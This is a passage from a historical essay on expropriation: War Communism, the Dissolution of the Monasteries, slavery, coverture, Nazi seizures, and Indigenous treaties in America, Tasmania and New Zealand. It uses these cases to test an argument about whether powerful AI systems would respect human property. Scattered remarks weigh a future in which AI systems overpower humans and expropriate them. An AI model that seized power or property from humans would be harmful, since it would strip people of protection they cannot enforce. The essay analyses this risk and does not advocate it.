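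The chance of being the next victim also depends on how clearly the current victim differs from everyone else. *The case for AI property rights* treats the security of property as a focal point and concedes that its argument fails if the strong would gain by switching to another focal point, such as a rule that protects only their own kind.

### Russia under War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia in late 1917, took property from almost everyone under a system historians call War Communism. They nationalized the banks in January 1918 and large-scale industry that June. By November 1920 the state owned even workshops with one or two workers. From the early summer of 1918, it also requisitioned grain to feed the cities and the army.

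*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives each year's output within the Soviet Union's later borders as a percentage of the 1913 level.

| Year | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 77 |
| 1918 | 61 | 31 | 74 | 47 |
| 1919 | 53 | 17 | 49 | 41 |
| 1920 | 50 | 17 | 44 | 41 |
| 1921 | 45 | 16 | 49 | 37 |
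| 1922 | 54 | 22 | 54 | 43 |

Russia was fighting a civil war for most of this time, so the seizures can't explain the whole decline. But Markevich and Harrison (2011) argue in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the worst of the fighting, and mostly in the industries the state took over first. The economy did not recover at first when the fighting died down.

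The timing is less conclusive than it looks. Large-scale industry had also depended most on orders for the First World War, which Russia left in March 1918, so some of its collapse would probably have happened under any government. Small-scale industry shrank by a third in 1919, well before the state nationalized the smallest workshops. The records are also poorest for 1918, the crucial year.

Comparisons between provinces are better evidence. Harrison and Markevich cite L. N. Litoshenko, who found that the area peasants sowed fell by a fifth between 1917 and 1919 in provinces with fighting and by 12% in those without. Silvana Malle's figures for grain-producing provinces south of Moscow show rye yields falling by more than 30% where there was fighting and by more than 20% elsewhere. More than half of the decline in provinces with fighting therefore seems to have had causes that also affected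 peaceful ones.

Requisitioning was one of these causes, since a peasant had little reason to grow grain that officials would take. But the war had also drawn men and horses away from farms everywhere, and peasants could find few manufactured goods to buy. Drought added to the damage in 1921. More than five million people may have died of hunger and disease in the famine, and historians have not been able to determine how much each cause contributed.

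The Russian figures are good evidence that taking nearly everyone's output is ruinous. They are weaker evidence that people fear being next when they see others' property taken, because a peasant who planted less in 1919 was reacting to the seizure of his own grain.

The order of the seizures fits the precedent argument better. Peasant communities took over most of the land that the nobles and the church lost after the revolution. Within months, the government was taking grain from the same peasants. It first accused the richer ones, the kulaks, of hoarding food. But the villages had less grain than officials believed, and the government eventually held whole villages and regions responsible for its quotas. There was no clear line between kulaks and other peasants at which it could stop. Still, the tsar's government had also imposed grain quotas in 1916, so the attack on the landlords was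 not the only reason the government went on to take the peasants' grain.

The Bolsheviks stopped requisitioning grain in March 1921, after sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in Tambov province threatened a new civil war. They let peasants sell their surplus again and allowed private trade and small industry. By 1928 income per head was back to about 97% of its 1913 level. The peasants had regained some rights because they could rebel and withhold grain. The nobles, who no longer had anything to withhold, never got their estates back.

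The recovery shows that markets can revive without compensation for earlier victims, but it didn't make the peasants safe. From 1929 Stalin forced them onto collective farms and took their grain again.

### The English monasteries

In England, a large seizure had very different results. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 monasteries and other religious houses and took their land, starting with the smaller ones. In 1536 Parliament passed a law covering houses with an income below £200 a year, and in it praised the larger ones for keeping good order. Around thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords at the time, and within four years they had lost their own houses too.

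The abbots would have been right to fear being next, but other landowners had much less to fear. They could see that the king was taking land from religious institutions, and many of them hoped to buy it. The seizures spread, but mainly to other religious property, such as endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead.

In the autumn of 1536 tens of thousands of people in northern England rebelled, partly to defend the monasteries from closure. Henry VIII promised concessions, waited for the rebels to go home, and executed their leaders the next year.

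Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, studied parishes where monasteries had owned land. Monks could not sell this land, but once the Crown had taken it, people could buy and sell it. It was also relatively free of the feudal tenures that encumbered other land, in some cases into the twentieth century. These parishes later had more landowning gentry, more innovation in farming, higher yields and a larger share of people working outside agriculture, and they eventually industrialized more.

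Heldring and colleagues attribute these gains to the new market in land. Because they compare parishes with one another, they can't rule out that the seizure also made owners throughout England less confident. A loss of confidence that was equal in every parish would not show up in their comparison. But Clark's evidence that buyers regarded English land as secure by 1600 suggests that any general loss of confidence did not last.

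### Why the results differed

The English seizure was clearly limited to monasteries, so merchants and squires could tell that they were not targets. A Russian peasant could not be sure that an official wouldn't call him a kulak. Henry also sold much of the land to private owners, who could keep what they earned from it, while the Bolsheviks banned private trade in food and kept returning to seize grain from later harvests.

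The two governments also took different kinds of things. Land remains after its owner has gone, and new owners may use it better. But a harvest exists only if someone plants it, and a government that takes it every year removes the reason to plant. The losses from general expropriation therefore give the strong a reason to spare people who work and invest, but much less reason to spare someone who merely owns land that others can use.

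Two cases can't show how much each difference mattered, and the Russian government was also fighting for survival. But the English case shows that a government can take the property of a whole class of owners without destroying property rights for everyone else. People denied full legal standing were exposed to the same risk.

Fear of being the next victim can protect a party that can neither reward nor punish the strong, but only while the strong cannot agree on a boundary that leaves them safe. Once the monastic land had been sold, its buyers had such a boundary and the power to defend it. When Queen Mary brought England back under the pope in 1554, Parliament made sure the buyers could keep the land.

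## People whom the law did not count as full persons

The buyers of monastic land could feel safe because the king had taken it from monks, a group they did not belong to. Lawmakers have similarly set whole groups apart by denying them full legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as by owning property, making contracts and suing. (Some writers now propose giving AI systems this capacity.) Owners who were full legal persons might have worried that the government would exclude them next and take their property too. Most seem not to have worried much, and the government usually did not do this.

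### Slavery in the United States

In 1860 Americans held nearly four million people in slavery. By common estimates, their market value exceeded that of all the country's railroads and factories. Slaveholders could sell these people, mortgage them or leave them to their children, and courts enforced the contracts.

Colonies and states set out the rules in slave codes. In 1662 Virginia's assembly made a child free or enslaved according to the status of the mother, so a planter's child by a woman he owned was also his property. In 1705 the assembly ordered parish officials to seize slaves' horses, cattle and hogs and sell them for the benefit of the poor. Louisiana's civil code of 1825 gave a master everything his slave possessed, except what he chose to let the slave keep. Many slaves raised vegetables or chickens for sale, but they couldn't sue a master who took the money.

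Dred Scott was an enslaved man from Missouri whose owner had taken him to live in Illinois and then in a northern territory, both of which banned slavery. Scott sued for his freedom, and in 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that Black people descended from slaves could not be citizens of the United States, so Scott had no right to sue in a federal court. In the same opinion, Taney held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, because freeing a slave merely for being there would deprive the owner of property without due process of law.

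The law tied slavery to African descent, so white owners had no reason to fear enslavement. Free Black Americans did have reason, because kidnappers seized some of them in northern states and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 barred an alleged runaway from testifying at his own hearing.

The ruling still alarmed many white northerners. Abraham Lincoln warned in 1858 that the Court might next stop states from excluding slavery. Some economic historians also link the ruling to a fall in the prices of western railroad securities in 1857, arguing that investors expected conflict over slavery in the territories. But these northerners were worried about the spread of slavery and the political power of slaveholders, and did not think the ruling put their own farms at risk.

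### Married women

Under coverture, a rule of English common law that most American states inherited, a wife's legal identity merged into her husband's. According to *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck 2001), she could not make contracts, buy or sell property, sue, or write a will. Her husband owned her wages and controlled any property she brought to the marriage, so a woman who ran her own farm lost control of it when she married. *Women's Liberation* (Doepke and Tertilt 2009) reports that single women, by contrast, had nearly the same economic rights as men.

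The law made exceptions where coverture was especially inconvenient. Queens, widows and women whose husbands had abandoned them could own land and sue in their own names. A husband could also allow his wife to trade independently, or sign a marriage settlement that reserved property for her. Geddes and Lueck cite a study of 638 settlements made in South Carolina between 1785 and 1830. Wealthy couples used them most, often to secure the wife's ownership of enslaved people, who had almost no rights.

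Coverture applied only to wives, so men had little reason to see it as a threat to their own property, but many had daughters who would come under it when they married.

### Contracts and decrees in Nazi Germany

Fraenkel (1941), in *The Dual State*, drew on five years as a Jewish lawyer in Nazi Berlin, where he could keep practicing because he had served in the First World War. He saw two systems operating side by side. In what he called the normative state, courts and officials followed statutes and precedents. In the prerogative state, the political police and the Nazi party did whatever they thought politically necessary, and no court could stop them. They could take over any case, but they left most business disputes alone.

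Fraenkel's examples are often mundane. A Bavarian town had agreed in 1882 to help pay its Catholic priest. After the Nazis came to power, it tried to back out, arguing that the revolution had changed everything, but a court made it pay. In another case, a sheep owner wanted to graze his herd in someone else's woods, and a local official backed him with the Nazi slogan that the common good comes before private gain. Prussia's highest civil court ruled for the owner of the woods. A third court told a mayor that he couldn't collect more in road taxes than the law allowed, however urgent he thought the need was.

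Fraenkel left cases involving Jews out of this part of his analysis, because judges had let Nazi principles override ordinary law where Jews were concerned. The government also robbed Jews by decree. In April 1938 it made those with assets worth more than 5,000 marks register them. After the pogrom that November, it fined German Jews a billion marks, kept the insurance payments for their wrecked shops, and barred them from retail trade. A decree in December let officials force the sale of Jewish firms and land. From November 1941 Jews living abroad lost all their remaining property, and the government applied this rule to many of the people it was deporting to their deaths.

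Historians disagree about how safe other German owners felt. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that industrial firms kept ample freedom to plan production and that the state generally respected freedom of contract. Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that this leaves out fear. The regime had forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933 and had in effect confiscated ore fields from the steel industry in 1937. In October 1938 someone, probably the steel executive Ernst Poensgen, wrote in a memo on a meeting of leading industrialists that business had never been in such danger. The writer expected expropriation if the government found the industrialists' performance unsatisfactory.

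Hayes makes a good case that large firms were afraid, but the executives he quotes feared losing their companies if they failed to produce what the government wanted. None of them connects this danger to what was happening to Jewish owners. Fear of the government even led banks to join in the expropriation rather than oppose it. According to Hayes, bankers worried in 1937 and 1938 that the state would create its own company to handle the transfer of Jewish businesses, and this made them keener to finance the transfers themselves.

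The boundary between Fraenkel's two states also moved. *Fraenkel's Dual State*, an article on labor law under the dictatorship, describes how officials came to direct the courts that had once checked them. Ordinary owners kept their property, but they therefore had less and less legal protection against the government.

### An expulsion and an internment

Medieval English law treated Jews as belonging to the Crown, so the king could tax them whenever he liked. In July 1290 Edward I ordered all of them, perhaps two or three thousand people, to leave the country by November 1. They could take money and movable goods, but the king seized their houses and the debts Christians owed them, and paid no compensation. Jews did not live openly in England again until the 1650s.

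Other English landowners seem to have welcomed the expulsion. Parliament granted Edward an exceptionally large tax that year, which raised about £116,000, and many historians think it did so partly in return for the expulsion. Landowners revolted only when the king took their own property. In 1297, after he seized wool and imposed new taxes to fight France, they made him confirm Magna Carta and promise not to take such levies again without common consent.

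Americans of Japanese descent had much better legal standing on paper. About two thirds of the roughly 120,000 people the army removed from the West Coast in 1942 were citizens. Many had only a week or so to sell a farm, shop or fishing boat before going to the camps, and buyers knew it. Some white farmers had lobbied for the removal, and one growers' group openly admitted that it wanted to get rid of its competitors. In Hawaii, people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population, and the economy depended on their labor. The authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them, although Japan had attacked Hawaii.

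The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that any later government claiming an urgent need could use the same principle. There is little sign that other property owners shared his fear of the precedent. The government detained thousands of German and Italian immigrants individually, but it left millions of Americans with German or Italian ancestors in their homes.

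Congress offered some compensation in 1948, and the government paid about $37 million. In 1983, a federal commission estimated that uncompensated losses of income and property came to between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 dollars. After a long campaign by Japanese Americans, Congress apologized in 1988 and granted $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people received the payment, but many of those who had lost a business in 1942 had already died.

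### Why husbands gave up some of their power

Married women gained property rights from legislatures that men elected. In 1840, no American state let wives own both separate property and their earnings. By 1880, 30 of the 38 states did, and by 1920, 45 of 48 did.

Geddes and Lueck argue that coverture had come to cost husbands money too. A wife who didn't own her wages had little reason to learn a skill or use it well, and her husband couldn't supervise her all day. Suppose she would earn 2 a week if he owned her wages and 10 if she did. If two fifths of the 10 went to household expenses he would otherwise have paid, he would gain 4 instead of 2. This difference matters more in a city with many skilled jobs than on a remote farm.

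Their data on the states from 1850 to 1920 fit this argument fairly well. A state that was average for the period in the size of its big cities, the share of girls in school and its wealth per person had a roughly 75% chance of having both laws. A state one standard deviation below average on all three had a 12% to 20% chance. However, the argument predicted that states with separate courts of equity, where couples could already sign settlements, would be slower to reform, and they weren't.

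A bigger difficulty is that less than 5% of married American women were in the labor force at the end of the nineteenth century, as Doepke and Tertilt note. They therefore look for what men could gain from the rights of women who stayed at home. In their model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he wants his daughters to have some power over their husbands. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and mothers in the model care more than fathers do about educating children. He therefore gains when other men's wives have more say.

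Suppose a law giving rights to all wives would make a man worse off by 10 units because he would lose control over his own wife. He would gain 4 units through his daughters' marriages and 3 through better-educated sons-in-law and daughters-in-law, so he opposes the law. If new industries make education more valuable and these gains rise to 6 and 7, he supports it. A rich father could already protect his own daughter with a settlement, but he could not use one to strengthen the position of a future son-in-law's mother.

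Families changed in the way this theory requires. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while primary schooling became nearly universal. In England, average school attendance among children aged five to fourteen rose from under 10% in 1850 to about 70% by the end of the century. Doepke and Tertilt also found that arguments in Parliament and the newspapers shifted from the rights of men to the needs of children. Still, cities, schools and women's organizations grew in the same decades, so it's hard to separate their effects.

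*The Economics of Women's Rights* (Tertilt, Doepke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes economic, political, labor and body rights. Women did not gain these rights all at once. Most American and English wives could own property decades before they could vote, and rules barring married women from some jobs were common until the Second World War. This is roughly what one would expect if men granted women the rights that also benefited men.

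The theory depends on men caring what happens to people whom the law does not count as full persons. Even fatherhood didn't guarantee this. Many slaveholders fathered enslaved children, and the Virginia rule of 1662 let them keep or sell these children as property.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Self-interest explains Britain's actions against slavery much less well. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies. Britain also spent sixty years pressing other countries to stop trading slaves. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that these efforts cost Britain 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867,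 and that about 5,000 Britons died as a result. For comparison, rich countries' aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

Most of the 1.8% was business that Britain gave up, so the figure depends on how much British trade would have grown with slavery. Naval and diplomatic costs and the payment to slaveholders made up less than a tenth of it. But Britain did lose business. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled.

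Kaufmann and Pape regard as discredited historians' older view that the sugar islands were already declining, which would have made abolition cheap. Supporters also understood that abolition would be costly. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

Kaufmann and Pape credit the end of British slavery to Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists and Baptists, who worshipped outside the Church of England or were breaking away from it. Many Dissenters saw slavery, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of a wider corruption for which God would punish England. Their three largest groups made up only about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s, but the two main parties were closely matched, and in 1832 the Whigs needed the Dissenters' support to win. Ending slavery was therefore in party leaders' own interest,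 because these voters demanded it on moral grounds.

Later votes in Parliament support this account. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that members voted against ending the naval patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. At their peak, the patrols used over 14% of the fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The largest drop came after Brazil, under British pressure, passed a law against the trade in 1850.

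Conscience can therefore protect people who have no leverage over their protectors, even at great expense. But Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because they knew of no other international moral effort in modern history that had cost as much.

### Who received the money, and who forced the issue

The 1833 law provided £20 million for slaveholders, or roughly £25 for each of the more than 800,000 enslaved people it began to free. The total was about 5% of Britain's yearly output, and the government finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Marginal Revolution defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. That may be true, since the slaveholders could have obstructed the law. The payment also showed other owners that Parliament would not take property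 without compensation, even property it had decided should never have existed.

Enslaved people had made slavery dangerous to keep. A revolt that began in 1791 ended it in Haiti. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled at the end of 1831, and although the colonists crushed the revolt, it convinced many people in Britain that more would follow. In the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands fled to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Most American slaveholders received no compensation when slavery ended, and the Fourteenth Amendment forbade paying them any. This was one of the largest seizures of legally recognized property in history, yet factory owners in Ohio had no reason to fear for their own property, because the rule covered only property in people. When the law clearly marks whom it excludes, everyone else can see that their own rights are not at risk,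 whether the excluded people are being robbed or freed.

Women also pushed for reform. Geddes and Lueck found that a state was more likely to have both property and earnings laws the longer a women's suffrage organization had existed there. Historians have seen little political activity by women's groups around the property acts themselves, so the link may partly reflect a climate that favored reform anyway.

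### Where exclusion can safely stop

Powerful actors can most safely deny some people the law's protection when everyone else can be sure of keeping it. The Nazis defined a Jew mainly by the religion of a person's grandparents, so most Germans could tell that they were safe. Russian peasants under War Communism had no similar way to tell whether they were safe.

However, a clear boundary between those the law protects and those it excludes holds only if the strong don't need more than the excluded have. Edward I needed money for a war and Hermann Göring needed exports to pay for one. Neither could get enough from Jews, so both then put pressure on other owners. Landowners and industrialists kept most of what they had because the ruler needed their cooperation, much as the strong members of the coalition model were safe from each other after eliminating the weakest. The Jews who were expelled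 or dispossessed had no such protection, and their removal didn't weaken the protection of other owners.

The legal boundary between full persons and others becomes less secure when those inside it have something at stake on the other side, such as a daughter's marriage, a religious duty or the risk of a revolt. A party that can neither reward nor punish the strong can't count on any of these. It may still be safe if its property is hard to tell apart from everyone else's. A bond in a Jewish family's safe looked the same as any other, so the Nazi government had to make Jews register their assets before it could take them systematically. In December 1938 it ordered them to deposit their shares and bonds in special bank accounts, which set these apart from other people's.

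## Treaties with Indigenous nations as the balance of power shifted

The early United States recognized Indigenous nations as owners of their land and signed treaties with them, much as it did with Spain. It had practical reasons to. In November 1791 a confederacy of nations north of the Ohio River killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning and destroyed most of the country's small army. These nations could also ally with the British in Canada. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that he would rather send troops against settlers intruding on Indian land than risk a war that would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

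By 1900 Indigenous nations had lost almost all of their land, although many of the treaties remained legally in force. The history of these treaties shows that an agreement can stop protecting a party that loses its leverage.

### When buying was cheaper than fighting

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Anderson and McChesney argued that settlers bought land as long as fighting for it would have cost them more than the price. The price depended on what each side expected from a fight.

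Suppose a valley is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to the nation living there. The settlers would win a fight 60% of the time, and fighting would cost them 30 and the nation 20. The settlers expect 60 − 30 = 30 from a fight, so they would pay up to 70 for the valley. The nation expects 40 − 20 = 20, so it would accept anything above 20. Both sides therefore prefer a sale at any price between 20 and 70 to a war. The table shows how the bargain changes with the circumstances.

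| Situation | Most the settlers will pay | Least the nation will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers fight for themselves and win 60% of the time | 70 | 20 |
| The same, but settlers first drive off the game, so the valley is worth only 60 to the nation | 70 | 4 |
| An army fights at taxpayers' expense and wins 90% of the time | 10 | nothing |
| The same, but the nation still expects to win 40% of the time | 10 | 20 |

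Once taxpayers pay for the army, war costs the settlers nothing, so they offer very little for land. An Indigenous nation that sees how the odds have changed will leave without a fight, but if it judges its chances by the last war, it will refuse the offer and war will follow.

The record broadly follows this pattern. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's data, which found that in each decade from 1790 to 1840 the United States signed far more treaties with Indigenous nations than it fought battles against them. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and became much more frequent after the Civil War. The army had about 8,500 men in 1845, just before the war with Mexico, and about 25,000 by the mid-1870s. Officers also needed wars to win promotion. According to The American Conservative, General William Sherman complained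 in 1866 that he could not see how to find "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

The larger army is only part of the explanation. The American Conservative also notes that many nations on the Great Plains followed the bison and had less clearly defined territories, which made it harder to settle who could sell which land. Congress ended treaty making in 1871, so the lack of treaties after that date is not evidence about anyone's costs. The larger army probably also kept better records of its battles than the settlers' militias had.

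In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, Kades agrees that the United States took little land by direct force but objects to a sharp division between raiding and trading. American officials combined purchases with threats and fraud, and they encouraged settlement that spread disease and reduced game before negotiations began. They also kept buyers from bidding against each other. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could buy land from Indigenous nations, so a nation could not seek a better offer from another buyer.

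Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo model this kind of pressure in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (2020). Settlers first choose how much violence to use, the nation then chooses how much to resist, and the settlers then make an offer. The settlers use violence because it lowers the price. Outside activists who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price. The model has no data on actual prices, but total payments suggest they were low. The Independent Institute puts total payments for Indian land by the twentieth century at about $800 million, or roughly 40 cents for each acre of the contiguous United States. In 1820 the government was reselling such land for at least $1.25 an acre.

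### How the terms worsened

The wording of the treaties changed along with the balance of power. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) describes a study of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. Software measured how similar the documents were to one another and arranged them along a line that captured the main way they differed. This method doesn't show what that difference means, so Spirling used documents that historians already knew well to establish which end of the line was harsh.

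Historians had often treated 1871 as the turning point, because the House of Representatives gained a say in Indian agreements that year. Spirling found that the terms changed little then and had already become harsher in the 1820s. He concludes that institutional arrangements make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

The timing fits the shift in the balance of power. After the War of 1812, Britain stopped supporting its Indigenous allies south of the Great Lakes, and Spain soon gave up Florida. The American population grew from about 4 million in 1790 to almost 13 million in 1830. However, a scale based on wording measures only how harsh a treaty's terms were, and a nation could also lose land because the government ignored a treaty with mild terms.

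### From Cherokee removal to allotment

The Cherokees of Georgia and neighboring states tried to protect themselves with American law. By the 1820s many of them had farms like their white neighbors', and some owned plantations worked by slaves. They adopted a written constitution in 1827. Georgia responded by declaring that its laws applied in Cherokee territory, where prospectors had found gold. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which funded moving eastern nations beyond the Mississippi. The House approved it by 102 to 97.

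Georgia then imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among the Cherokees without a state license. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia still kept Worcester in prison until the next year, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make the state obey. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, with no authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all the eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Most Cherokees protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 people from their homes. Perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west.

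The House later grew tired of paying for treaties that only the president and the Senate could approve. In 1871 it secured a clause in a spending bill that ended treaty making but left existing treaties in force. *Treaties and Treaty Making* notes that the government continued to sign "agreements" with Indigenous nations.

The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the government to divide reservations into private plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and to sell the rest as "surplus". Some of its supporters believed that private ownership would help Native families. Indigenous nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million when Congress ended the policy in 1934. About two thirds of the loss was this "surplus" land. Much of the rest was plots that individual owners sold or lost over unpaid taxes.

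The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf challenged this policy in court. Under an 1867 treaty, his people and their neighbors could lose no more land unless three quarters of their adult men signed. But Congress opened their reservation to settlers without enough valid signatures. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break an Indian treaty whenever it chose, and that judges had to presume it had acted in good faith. The ruling made the commitment problem part of the law, since the government had to keep its promises only as long as it wanted to.

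### Whether removal was a costly mistake

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that removal was irrational even from a selfish American point of view. As president, Jefferson wanted Indigenous people to take up modern farming, because they would then need much less land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokees did this successfully. According to Assadi, Jackson abandoned the policy because of racist ideology and because the government lacked the police to keep white intruders out. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. If Assadi is right, the Cherokees' fate is weak evidence of what calculating AI systems would do.

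Removal did have drawbacks for the government and its supporters. Jenkins and Gray (2023) found that congressmen from anti-Jackson districts who voted for removal won reelection significantly less often than those who voted against it. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million, six times the price in the Cherokee treaty.

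Jackson's policy was less of a departure than Assadi suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Indian land titles in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, since they would then sell land to pay those debts. He also expected that some nations would have to move beyond the Mississippi. The historians Theda Perdue and Michael Green, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101 Treaties and Councils in 1819 200 Years Ago*, describe removal as in one sense a continuation of what Europeans had done since they arrived. Spirling's results also suggest this, because Jackson did not become president until 1829.

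Jefferson's plan also assumed that successful farmers would sell their spare land, but the Cherokees became less willing to sell. Their constitution declared their borders permanent, and their laws made selling land without permission a capital crime. Cotton planters wanted more land, and a Cherokee farm with cleared fields and an orchard was worth more to a settler than forest. Georgia gave the farms away by lottery. Tens of thousands of people entered, and the winners evidently did not worry that the state would take their land next.

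Weak policing was a real problem, but it was partly a political choice. An 1807 law let the president use soldiers to evict squatters, but presidents rarely did. From 1830 Congress passed a series of laws that gave squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied. Yet in 1838 the government assembled about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to round up the Cherokees. Many of those militiamen would probably have refused to evict white Georgians, so more troops alone would not have protected the Cherokees.

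It's harder to say whether removal made other nations refuse to negotiate later. Assadi doesn't estimate this effect, and the United States still signed dozens of treaties in the 1850s. But nations with no better option might have signed even if they expected the government to cheat them.

Removal may well have been a bad bargain for Americans as a whole, but it could still have been a good one for the people who demanded it, because Georgians who won farms did not have to pay for the Seminole war themselves. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi conceded to Filan that the alternative, Jefferson's plan, involved a "semi-coerced sale" of most of the land and was economically rational though not necessarily just. Under that plan, the Cherokees might have kept about a tenth of what they owned.

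### Tasmania

Assadi's clearest example of total expropriation that benefited the expropriators is the British colonization of Tasmania. He emphasizes that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had very simple technology, shared no legal system with the British, and had no authorities the British could negotiate with.

By 1830 the colonists were grazing about a million sheep, many of them on Aboriginal hunting grounds. But the war that began in the mid-1820s killed more than 200 colonists in a population of about 24,000. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The men captured two people, and the operation cost around £30,000, roughly half of the colony's yearly budget.

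Negotiation worked better. The government employed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, who traveled with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the survivors to leave their land. The government sent them to Flinders Island, where disease killed many of them. In 1846 a group of survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement that Robinson had made with them and that they had kept their side of it. So it was possible to negotiate with the Tasmanians, but once they had left, they had no means of making the British keep their promises. (The Aboriginal community in Tasmania today descends largely from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.)

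Filan objected that the gap between AI systems and humans will presumably become as large as the one in Tasmania. Assadi replied that humans and AI systems would by then have shared a property system for a long time. American history gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough to protect humans. The Cherokees had adopted much of the settlers' law before they lost their land, and allotment gave Native families individual plots within the American property system. Sharing property law did not stop the stronger party from rewriting it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because American law never gave these owners the same standing as white owners.

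### The Treaty of Waitangi

New Zealand had different institutions but a similar outcome. In 1840 Māori chiefs began signing the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Its English text gave the Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text used a word closer to "governorship" and promised the chiefs full authority over their lands. The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy Māori land, which limited competition among buyers, as *M'Intosh* had in America. In 1848 the Crown bought more than 13 million acres of the South Island for £2,000.

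When Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand among perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom had muskets. By 1858 Europeans were slightly more numerous. War broke out in 1860, and the government later confiscated large areas of land, including some from Māori who had not fought against it. From 1865 a new land court turned shared Māori ownership into individual titles, which were easier to buy. In 1877 a judge dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity".

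The treaty regained importance in 1975, when Parliament created a tribunal to hear Māori complaints about breaches of it. Since the 1990s the government has apologized to many Māori groups and paid them compensation, often estimated at 1% or 2% of the value of what they lost. In April 2025, after tens of thousands of people had marched against a bill to redefine the treaty's principles, Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11.

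### Why American courts began to enforce old treaties

In 1868 the Lakota and their allies forced the United States to abandon several forts in their territory. The peace treaty guaranteed them a large reservation that included the Black Hills. After prospectors found gold there, Congress refused to supply the food it had promised unless the Sioux gave up the hills, and in 1877 it took them. Only about a tenth of the adult men had signed the agreement to give up the land, although the treaty required three quarters. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest, over $100 million in all. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land back. With interest, the fund has grown to well over $1 billion.

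*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) concerned the land that the Muscogee (Creek) Nation had received in exchange for its eastern territory. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that about 3 million acres, including most of Tulsa, were still a reservation for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never clearly ended the reservation. Oklahoma therefore had no power to prosecute Native people for major crimes there, but the decision did not change who owned the land.

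The reach of *McGirt* is still in dispute. In 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people who commit crimes against Native people on reservations. In 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend *McGirt* to income tax, but that June Tulsa agreed to leave criminal cases against Native defendants on the reservation to the Muscogee Nation. In the same month President Donald Trump issued a memorandum withdrawing from an agreement to restore salmon in the Columbia River basin, where four tribes have treaty rights to fish. The tribes can still enforce those older rights in court.

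Indigenous nations had not regained the military power that first won them these treaties, but willing judges could still enforce the treaties, partly because Congress never repealed the texts. In this respect the clause in the 1871 spending bill mattered more than Spirling's results suggest. The courts also often needed permission from Congress to hear claims. Until 1946 a tribe generally needed a special act to sue the government over a broken treaty, and in 1978 Congress waived a legal rule that had blocked the Sioux claim.

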